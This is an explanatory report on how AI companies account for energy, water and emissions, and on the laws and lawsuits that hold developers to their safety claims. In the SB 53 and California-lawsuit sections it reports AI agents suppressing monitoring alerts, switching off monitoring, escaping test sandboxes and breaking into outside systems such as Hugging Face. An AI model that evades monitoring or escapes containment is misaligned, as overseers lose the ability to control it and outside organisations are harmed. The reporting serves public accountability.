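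A company can also claim "100% renewable" electricity and still report millions of tonnes of emissions. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported 100% for 2025 alongside market-based emissions of 2.8 million tonnes and location-based emissions of 15.1 million, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. The percentage compares total clean supply with total use, worldwide and over the whole year, so extra wind power in Europe can offset coal power in Asia. Two thirds of the 2.8 million tonnes come from Asia and the Pacific. Google also aims to use clean electricity at every hour on every grid where it operates. This would close the gap, but progress towards that target stalled in 2025.

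The location-based figure is better for judging what a data centre adds to the load on its local grid. It does not account for a company paying for new clean power, so readers also need the market-based figure and details of the contracts behind it.

### How far the totals can be trusted

Supply chains now account for most of these companies' reported emissions, but they are the part the companies measure least. Alphabet's scope 3 total for 2025 was 15.9 million tonnes. Data from suppliers covered only about 2% of the emissions from purchased goods and services, and about 7% of those from capital goods such as servers and buildings. Alphabet estimated the rest, partly from models of hardware manufacturing and partly by multiplying what it spent by an industry average for emissions per dollar. Under the spending method, a rise in chip prices can raise the estimate even if the factories emit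 no more than before.

Accounting firms check the figures, but less thoroughly than they check financial accounts. Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's data and found nothing that needed a material change. A review mainly involves asking questions and looking for figures that seem out of line, and the firm describes it as "substantially less in extent" than an examination. Deloitte did a similar review for Microsoft. Neither firm assessed progress towards the companies' targets.

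Ernst & Young's report also warns that there are no complete data outside Europe on which clean electricity other buyers have already claimed. Two companies may therefore count the same clean power, one through a certificate and the other through the grid average.

Companies also choose what counts towards their own targets. Microsoft's emissions grew by 27% under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and by 25% under the company's own criteria. Most news reports used the 25% figure. ESG Dive explains that Google excludes some purchases, including certain food, from the footprint it uses for its targets. The choice of footprint affects other claims too. Brandt writes that nine Google products helped others avoid about 41 million tonnes of emissions, "roughly three times" Google's own. The ratio is 2.2 when measured against Alphabet's full total of 18.8 million tonnes.

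Brandt also argues that Google has shown it can separate its growth from its carbon footprint, because operational emissions fell by 2% while electricity demand rose by 37%. This is true of market-based operational emissions, but supply-chain emissions rose by 25% in the same year, largely because of the machines Google bought to grow.

### Water used and water returned

A data centre returns some of the water it withdraws to the local treatment plant. The rest, which mostly evaporates while cooling the machines, counts as consumed. Alphabet withdrew 14.7 billion gallons in 2025, discharged 3.8 billion and consumed 10.9 billion, or about 41 billion litres. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that this was 34% more than in 2024. These totals exclude the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

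Companies work towards their water targets by paying for projects such as restoring wetlands or mending leaking pipes. According to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), the company supported 165 projects in 97 river basins, which replenished about 7.7 billion gallons of water. Google calculates this as 78% of its freshwater use, but it is 71% of all the water the company consumed.

Neither percentage shows whether a particular town's river is better off, because water restored in one basin doesn't help another. Meta's target addresses this better than most. The company promises to restore twice the water it consumes in regions of high water stress, where demand is highest relative to supply. Areas of high or extremely high stress account for 48% of Microsoft's water consumption. Microsoft also publishes its data centres' water and electricity use by location, which residents can use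 far more easily than a global total.

### What carbon removal can offset

In June 2026 Anthropic joined Frontier, a group of companies that promises to buy carbon removal so that suppliers can raise money to build plants. Buyers including Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and Anthropic jointly committed $915 million, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Frontier does not give Anthropic's share, and Anthropic publishes no emissions total, so outsiders cannot work out how much of its footprint the purchases might cover.

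Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for example in rock or deep underground. If the storage lasts and the removal would not have happened otherwise, a tonne removed can balance a tonne emitted. But removal still happens on a small scale. Frontier's suppliers delivered about 23,000 tonnes in 2025, less than Alphabet emits in eleven hours.

Trellis reports that Frontier's members had earlier signed contracts worth almost $700 million for 1.8 million tonnes of carbon removal, or about $390 a tonne. At that price, the new $915 million would buy roughly 2.3 million tonnes, an eighth of what Alphabet emitted in 2025, and the contracts can run until 2040. Frontier expects prices to fall and presents the money mainly as a way to develop the technology until governments pay for it, which is a more convincing case for the pledge than any claim that it cancels today's emissions.

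Some carbon removal methods also compete with data centres for power. Frontier assumes that capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air takes 2 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. Generating that much on Northmere's grid would emit 0.8 tonnes, so each tonne captured would mean a net removal of only 0.2 tonnes. Capturing a billion tonnes a year would take 2,000 terawatt-hours of clean electricity.

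Carbon removal can offset greenhouse gas emissions, but not the harm to people who breathe a gas turbine's fumes or the effects of a data centre's water use on people who rely on the same river.

### The energy behind one prompt

Most users see claims about a single prompt, meaning one request to a chatbot. In August 2025 Google published a figure for its Gemini app, with its method. The median text prompt, the one in the middle if all prompts stood in order of energy use, took 0.24 watt-hours. Google reached this by adding four parts:

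- 0.14 watt-hours for the AI chips that were working on prompts
- 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory beside them
- 0.02 for idle machines that Google keeps ready in case demand rises
- 0.02 for cooling and for losses in supplying power

Google also used a narrower method that counts only busy AI chips and got 0.10 watt-hours, so the choice of what to count changes the result by a factor of 2.4 on its own.

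Two other developers had published figures that summer. In June, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining what this covered. In July the French developer Mistral released a life-cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2, which it carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, ADEME.

| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
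|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | "Average query" | Answer of 400 tokens (word pieces), about a page |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 g | Not given | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 ml | About 0.32 ml | 45 ml |
| Idle machines and cooling | Included | Not stated | No breakdown given |
| Training the model | Excluded | Not stated | Excluded here; counted in a separate total |

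Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, and its emissions figure about 38 times. These ratios don't show that Mistral's model is that much more wasteful, because the companies measured different things. Google counted only the water its data centres consume, while Mistral counted the whole life cycle, including water used to generate electricity and make hardware. Mistral's figures are also for a full page of text, which is probably longer than Gemini's median answer. Google used market-based emissions, so its clean-energy contracts lower the result. At Alphabet's company-wide averages for 2025, the electricity for a 0.24 watt-hour prompt produces roughly 0.015 grams of emissions under market-based accounting and 0.08 grams under location-based accounting.

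Training can add a lot or very little to the energy used per prompt, depending on how many prompts the model answers. If training took 50 million kilowatt-hours (an invented figure) and the model answered 100 billion prompts, training would add 0.5 watt-hours to each, more than twice Google's figure. If the model answered a trillion prompts, training would add only 0.05 watt-hours to each. Mistral put the emissions from training its model and running it for 18 months at 20,400 tonnes.

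A median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding requests use. If 90 of 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten use 30 each, the median is 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 3.2, and those ten prompts use 93% of the electricity. Altman's "average" may be a mean, which would make it a different measure from Google's median.

Energy use varies widely between requests. In February 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours, while one with an input of 100,000 tokens used about 40. Models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens, and agents, which call a model repeatedly to finish a task, can use more still. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Couch estimated that a median session with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used about 40 watt-hours, roughly as much as 170 median Gemini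 prompts. Anthropic publishes no figure, so Couch combined a personal record of tokens with outside guesses about energy per token. None of the three developers' figures covers an agent's task.

The published figures are also old. In its 2026 material, Google still relied on data from May 2024 and May 2025, and noted that the energy used per prompt would change as models and users' habits changed.

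### Why total use keeps rising

Google said that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, but the company's electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025. Demand also depends on how many prompts people and programs send. For example, if the energy per prompt fell 33-fold while the number of prompts rose 45-fold, prompts would use 36% more electricity overall. Training, video, search and other data-centre work also add to demand.

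Efficiency can even increase demand for energy. When each prompt costs less to run, it becomes worthwhile to put AI into every search or to let an agent work all night, and those uses may consume far more energy than the median prompt.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) measures electricity use for whole data centres, which avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what to include. It estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects that they will use 1,000 in 2030, growth of nearly 16% a year. These totals include non-AI computing, such as email and film streaming. The projection is based on governments' stated policies and could be too high if grids cannot connect new sites in time.

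### Who pays for the power

Households near data centres worry about their electricity bills as well as the climate. On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, the companies pledged to build, buy or fund enough new generation for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect them. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presents the pledge as ensuring that growth will not raise families' costs.

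In July, 23 governors and 187 utilities and data centre developers joined the pledge, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’*. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that energy experts have questioned how much it will protect households, and that critics point out it is voluntary. A committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill similar to the pledge, Missoula Current reported.

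Amazon already says it pays the full electricity costs of its data centres, and Google says its contracts cover all the costs of the power it uses. A company can do this and still raise electricity prices for other customers. Suppose other customers in Northmere's region buy 10 million megawatt-hours at $50 each, and Northmere's arrival pushes the market price to $55. Northmere pays its own $110 million bill in full, but the other customers together pay $50 million more. New generation limits the price rise if it arrives on time. A large new customer can also lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed cost of power lines.

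Anthropic is not among the seven signatories, but its pledge of February 2026 deals with this problem more directly. The company promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and, where new generation isn't yet running, to estimate and cover the price rises that its demand causes. The second promise depends heavily on that estimate, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data centre. Outsiders could check that promise only if Anthropic published its calculation and the payments. Promises about grid upgrades are easier to check because state regulators generally have to approve US utilities' charges, though some contracts with data centres are confidential.

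### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the local grid could supply it, and brought in gas turbines to provide the rest of the power. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. xAI initially had no air permit for them. The county health department considered temporary turbines exempt from needing one for their first 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the civil rights organisation NAACP in the dispute, argued that this exemption did not cover turbines that large. xAI said its temporary units complied with all applicable laws.

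In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) then counted 35 in aerial photographs. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of them were on, but in April SELC released thermal images showing at least 33 giving off heat. Heat indicates that a turbine has run recently, but not for how long or at what power. The images were still strong evidence against the mayor's claim, and SELC got them without entering the site.

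Air measurements have been less conclusive. City-commissioned tests on two days in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered. SELC objected that the tests had left out ozone, a main component of smog. Using satellite data, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. Two days of testing can easily miss a peak, and satellite readings also include pollution from nearby roads and industry, so neither result shows how much the turbines contributed.

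In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. The permit made future operation easier to check, but did not decide whether xAI had needed one earlier. In a new rule on turbines in January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency declined to create an exemption for large turbines that are portable or temporary. This supports SELC's reading of the law, but is not a finding against xAI.

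An outsider can also use the permit to make a rough estimate of emissions that xAI does not publish. The 15 turbines have a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. If they ran at full power all year, they would generate about 2.2 million megawatt-hours and, at half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, emit about 1.1 million tonnes. The true figure is probably lower, since turbines seldom run at full power all year, but even a tenth of that estimate would exceed the 86,100 tonnes that Alphabet reports for its direct emissions worldwide.

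### What EU law requires developers to record

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers that do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing power they used. On the form provided in the EU's Code of Practice, developers report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the amount of computation the model needs in use. Companies that did not sign that part of the Code, such as Meta and xAI, still have to meet the Act's requirement. The Act exempts free and open-source models unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

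The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, and the Act requires them to protect any trade secrets in it. These provisions give the public no right to see it. Developers must separately give information to businesses that build on their models, but that information need not include energy use. The documentation rules do not require developers to record water use or emissions.

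Another EU law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each site's energy and water use to a European database every year. The Commission publishes only totals for groups of sites, so anyone who wants the figures for a particular data centre still has to ask its owner.

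## When can a regulator or a court hold a developer to its statements?

A company that breaks a public promise usually breaks no law, because such a promise is rarely a contract. There are two main exceptions. First, some governments now require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its framework breaks the law. Second, much older laws forbid companies to deceive the public, and they apply to blog posts about AI safety as well as to advertisements.

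### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

California's SB 53 is the leading American example of the first kind of law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. SB 53 contains no such duty, though legislators wrote in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care".

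Whether a company falls under SB 53 depends on computing power and revenue. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Suppose Northmere AI, the invented company from earlier examples, uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to fine-tune it. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so Northmere is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer only if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty to publish a framework and the penalties for breaking the law's publication, reporting and honesty rules apply only to large developers.

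A large developer's framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. A company could probably satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it hires them when it sees a need.

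The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the types the law lists, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a biological weapon.

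When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played, which it can do in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, so that an investigator can later compare it with the public version. For models used internally, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

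### Changing the framework, and lying about it

A company may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard that the justification must meet. Because the 30 days start when the company makes the change, it could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and tell the public four weeks later. It is unclear which version would bind the company before it publishes the change.

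SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, wherever those statements appear. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement in a voluntary policy, a speech or a post on X can therefore break the law, even though the official framework is the only policy a developer is legally required to follow.

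The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". OpenAI made a statement about its compliance when it said it was confident that it had followed its framework in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. If a court decided that OpenAI had broken the framework, the company could still avoid a second penalty, for the statement, by showing that its reading of the disputed clause was honest and reasonable. The clause was unclear enough to give OpenAI a fair chance of showing this.

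### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to, alters or copies model weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
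- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is surprisingly short. A foreign intelligence service could copy all the weights of a frontier model, and the developer would not have to report it under the first item until somebody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

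The fourth item may matter more for a later discovery. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state depends on whether the agents deceived the company and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of them every year, starting in January 2027.

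Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. A worker who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

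These protections don't cover someone who takes the same information to a journalist or an outside evaluator. They also exclude employees in other jobs, such as an engineer who happens to find a falsified test result, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of lawbreaking to the authorities.

A large developer that violates its framework, misses a report or makes a banned statement can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter such a large company, although the publicity and the lawyers' questions might.

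### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. As of December 2026, only California's law is in effect. The table draws on the statutes, the EU Code and reports on the state laws by The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

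| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where needed |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | Required | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
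| Outside checks | Company describes its approach | No audit required | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

Illinois is the first state to require regular audits. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, as California can, and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European rules combine a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice describes one way to meet these requirements. Meta, which declined to sign the code, must show the regulator by other means that it complies with the Act.

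The Code closes some of the gaps in SB 53. Signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. They also send the AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model, while the public may see only summaries. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the European Commission can order changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. European officials can therefore check a developer's claims much more thoroughly than Californian officials can, though the public may learn less.

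State disclosure laws may also face constitutional challenges. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data. Sokhansanj explains that xAI considers this requirement an unlawful taking of its trade secrets and compelled speech, and that companies could make similar arguments against other transparency laws. The trade secrets argument looks weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact them. Congress could also override the state laws, and a comprehensive federal bill is still pending.

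### How the law against deception applies

A state can act against a misleading claim without an AI statute. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, and "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company meant no harm. When the attorney general sues, the state doesn't have to show that any particular person believed the claim or lost money. Unlike SB 53, the law has no general exception for honest mistakes.

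Courts treat statements of fact, promises and boasts differently. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or keeps advertising it after abandoning it. A sincere promise that the company later breaks is usually not deceptive. A boast too vague to test is not deceptive either.

The table applies both routes to statements by Northmere, supposing that it has grown large enough for SB 53 to apply in full.

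| Northmere's statement | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| "Our test systems have no internet connection" (they do) | Violation if it concerns catastrophic risk, unless the belief was honest and reasonable | Violation if likely to deceive the public |
| "We will stop training any model that scores above 40%", in its legal framework | Must obey until it changes the framework | Deceptive if insincere; breaking it may also be an "unlawful" practice |
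| The same promise in a voluntary policy | No duty to obey; possible violation if insincere | Deceptive if insincere |
| "We take safety seriously" | Almost never a violation | Almost never a violation |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California used the older route against OpenAI. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for OpenAI's records in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

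The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tests experimental models. The state says OpenAI assured them that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and kept them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent a breakout. But according to the state, OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

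The state also alleges that the break-in was one of many. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The other targets allegedly included databases of widely used code and foreign government databases that held health information. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These allegations are not yet findings. The state makes them "on information and belief", the usual wording for claims it has still to prove.

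The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and news reports name the same two laws. SB 53 could still matter, because breaking it can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies closely resembles a charge under SB 53. But the state does not need SB 53 to win, because it can argue that OpenAI deceived the public about testing without showing that any of the company's statements concerned a catastrophe of the size that SB 53 defines.

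*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against unfair practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The Associated Press reported that California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) adds monetary damages, but the complaint's title mentions only penalties and equitable relief (remedies such as orders and repayment).

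At $2,500 each, 400 violations would reach the $1 million in SB 53, and a court may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under the law that sets the $2,500 penalty and a related one on false advertising. No one knows how a court would count the readers of a safety framework.

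OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, told affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

The first part of this reply is true, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins by their models. It is a reasonable complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception. If OpenAI told the public that its sandboxes would contain its models and had good reason to doubt it, the failure of other companies' sandboxes would not make that statement true.

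The deception claim may depend on OpenAI's exact words. Its May statement about sandboxes was literally accurate, but such a statement can still mislead if it leaves out something important, such as repeated escapes. OpenAI could answer that it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so nobody had reason to think its tests were risk-free. The state uses the same warnings to argue that the attack was foreseeable.

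The nuisance claim depends less on OpenAI's words. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and the usual remedy is an order to end it. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. California is asking the court to treat the danger of future break-ins as a nuisance too, which may be harder because the lead paint was already on the walls. The case is less than three weeks old, and defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond to a complaint.

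### The suits over ChatGPT and over AI development itself

Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

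Florida had sued in June. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims under the state's deceptive practices law, along with negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and, against OpenAI, fraudulent misrepresentation. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. All these cases are pending. They concern a product the public uses, so the states can point to particular users and the chatbot's replies to them. California lacks such evidence for most of the claims OpenAI made about its internal tests.

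On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They argue that further development of the most advanced models is an unfair business practice, and they want a court in San Francisco to stop it. This case, too, has only just begun. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that Congress and several states have chosen to regulate.

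The nonprofits' evidence against the companies includes warnings by company leaders that AI could threaten humanity. In California's suit, OpenAI may instead suffer for having sounded too reassuring. A cautious lawyer who read both complaints might advise a company to say less about both its safeguards and its risks.

### Does legal risk make promises vaguer?

Critics of SB 53 object that companies write the rules by which the state judges them. Suppose Northmere could write either "We will pause training within 24 hours if a model scores above 40% on the test" or "We will take appropriate action if a model shows concerning capabilities" in its framework. If it then took 30 hours to pause, the first sentence would expose it to a penalty and the second almost certainly wouldn't. SB 53 allows the second sentence, so a company that considers the two otherwise equally good for business will choose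 it.

The general law on deception also encourages developers to be vague, because courts punish specific falsehoods but excuse vague boasts. It applies to companies outside SB 53 too. The effect could be strongest on careful companies, since a firm that ignores its own documents may also ignore its lawyers' advice about them.

Actual frameworks are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to comply with the law, with fewer firm safeguards than their voluntary policies. But Anthropic also loosened its voluntary policy, citing competition. Legal risk can also produce more precise rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, when lawsuits were an obvious prospect, OpenAI set its staff the 30-minute deadline for clearing the most severe alerts. A company under suspicion needs to convince regulators and customers that it has changed, and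 a vague promise of "appropriate action" won't convince many of them.

SB 53's ban on false statements covers a company's voluntary safety policy as well as the framework the law requires. If Anthropic claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy while secretly ignoring it, the claim could break the law even though the policy itself isn't binding. Separating the two documents therefore gives companies less protection than it may seem to, though it does leave them free to change the voluntary policy openly.

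Developers would have less incentive to be vague if vagueness had consequences. A regulator could reject a framework that no outsider could test, or a court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care, regardless of what it had promised. SB 1047 would have moved toward the second approach. Under a duty of care, Northmere could not avoid liability by writing "appropriate", because the judge would compare its conduct with what a careful developer would have done. But judges would have to work out what a careful developer does, in a field where the experts disagree.

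### Open-ended rules and what it takes to check them

That disagreement is the best argument for SB 53's design. Dean Ball defends open-ended frameworks because legislators cannot yet know which standards are best. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence now. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and which called it "trust but verify".

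The argument for open-ended wording is convincing for technical details. A statute that had fixed a particular cybersecurity test in 2025 would already be out of date, and SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may not last. The law requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year. The argument is less convincing for procedure, because legislators need no special knowledge of AI to require that a framework state who decides, what evidence they must see and how soon they must act. They could also require a company to publish a looser rule before relying on it.

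Verification is the weaker part of California's system. Under SB 53, companies write summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, but the law gives the office no power to inspect a company or test a model. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but if California's account of its dealings with OpenAI is right, a company can hand over very little in response, and the state must then go to court to seek the rest.

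Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. If officials accept a vague framework that merely mentions each of the ten subjects, other companies will learn that this is enough, and officials will find it awkward to ask for more later.

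Officials will also need people who understand the evidence. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Of the others, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served as an adviser, has joined OpenAI.

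## What can auditors with inside access verify?

Under SB 53, California officials cannot inspect a developer or test its models, and Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028. For now, outsiders in the US mostly need a company's permission to see more than it publishes. In September 2026, six companies promised to bring in external auditors or evaluators. An external auditor checks a company's practice against a stated standard and reports the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

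### Three jobs that people call an audit

Suppose Northmere's framework contains the rule from the last section, that the company will pause training within 24 hours if a model scores above 40% on a test of dangerous abilities. Outsiders might run the test and find that the model scores 45%, then read the training logs and find that Northmere paused after 20 hours, as the rule requires. But if a model that scores 25% can already help someone make a weapon, the 40% limit was far too high, and Northmere has built a dangerous model while following its framework.

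Testing a model, checking that a company followed its framework and judging whether the framework is adequate are separate jobs. Inside access helps most with checking compliance. Outsiders can already test any model on sale, and SaferAI graded twelve frameworks from the documents alone. But outsiders can't confirm whether Google ran the extra safety evaluations of Deep Think that it mentioned in February, or whether OpenAI's staff clear the most severe alerts within 30 minutes. An auditor with Google's records and OpenAI's alert records could probably settle both questions quickly, without judging how dangerous AI is.

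### What a sound audit needs

Auditors need a standard to check against, and frontier AI doesn't have one yet. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has settled what a rigorous audit of a frontier AI company involves. Two auditors could therefore examine the same company and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily." He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Staff can explain which documents matter and which rules everyone ignores.

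Close contact with staff can weaken an auditor's independence. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". US financial auditing rules partly address this problem by requiring the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. AI companies could rotate their assessors too, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

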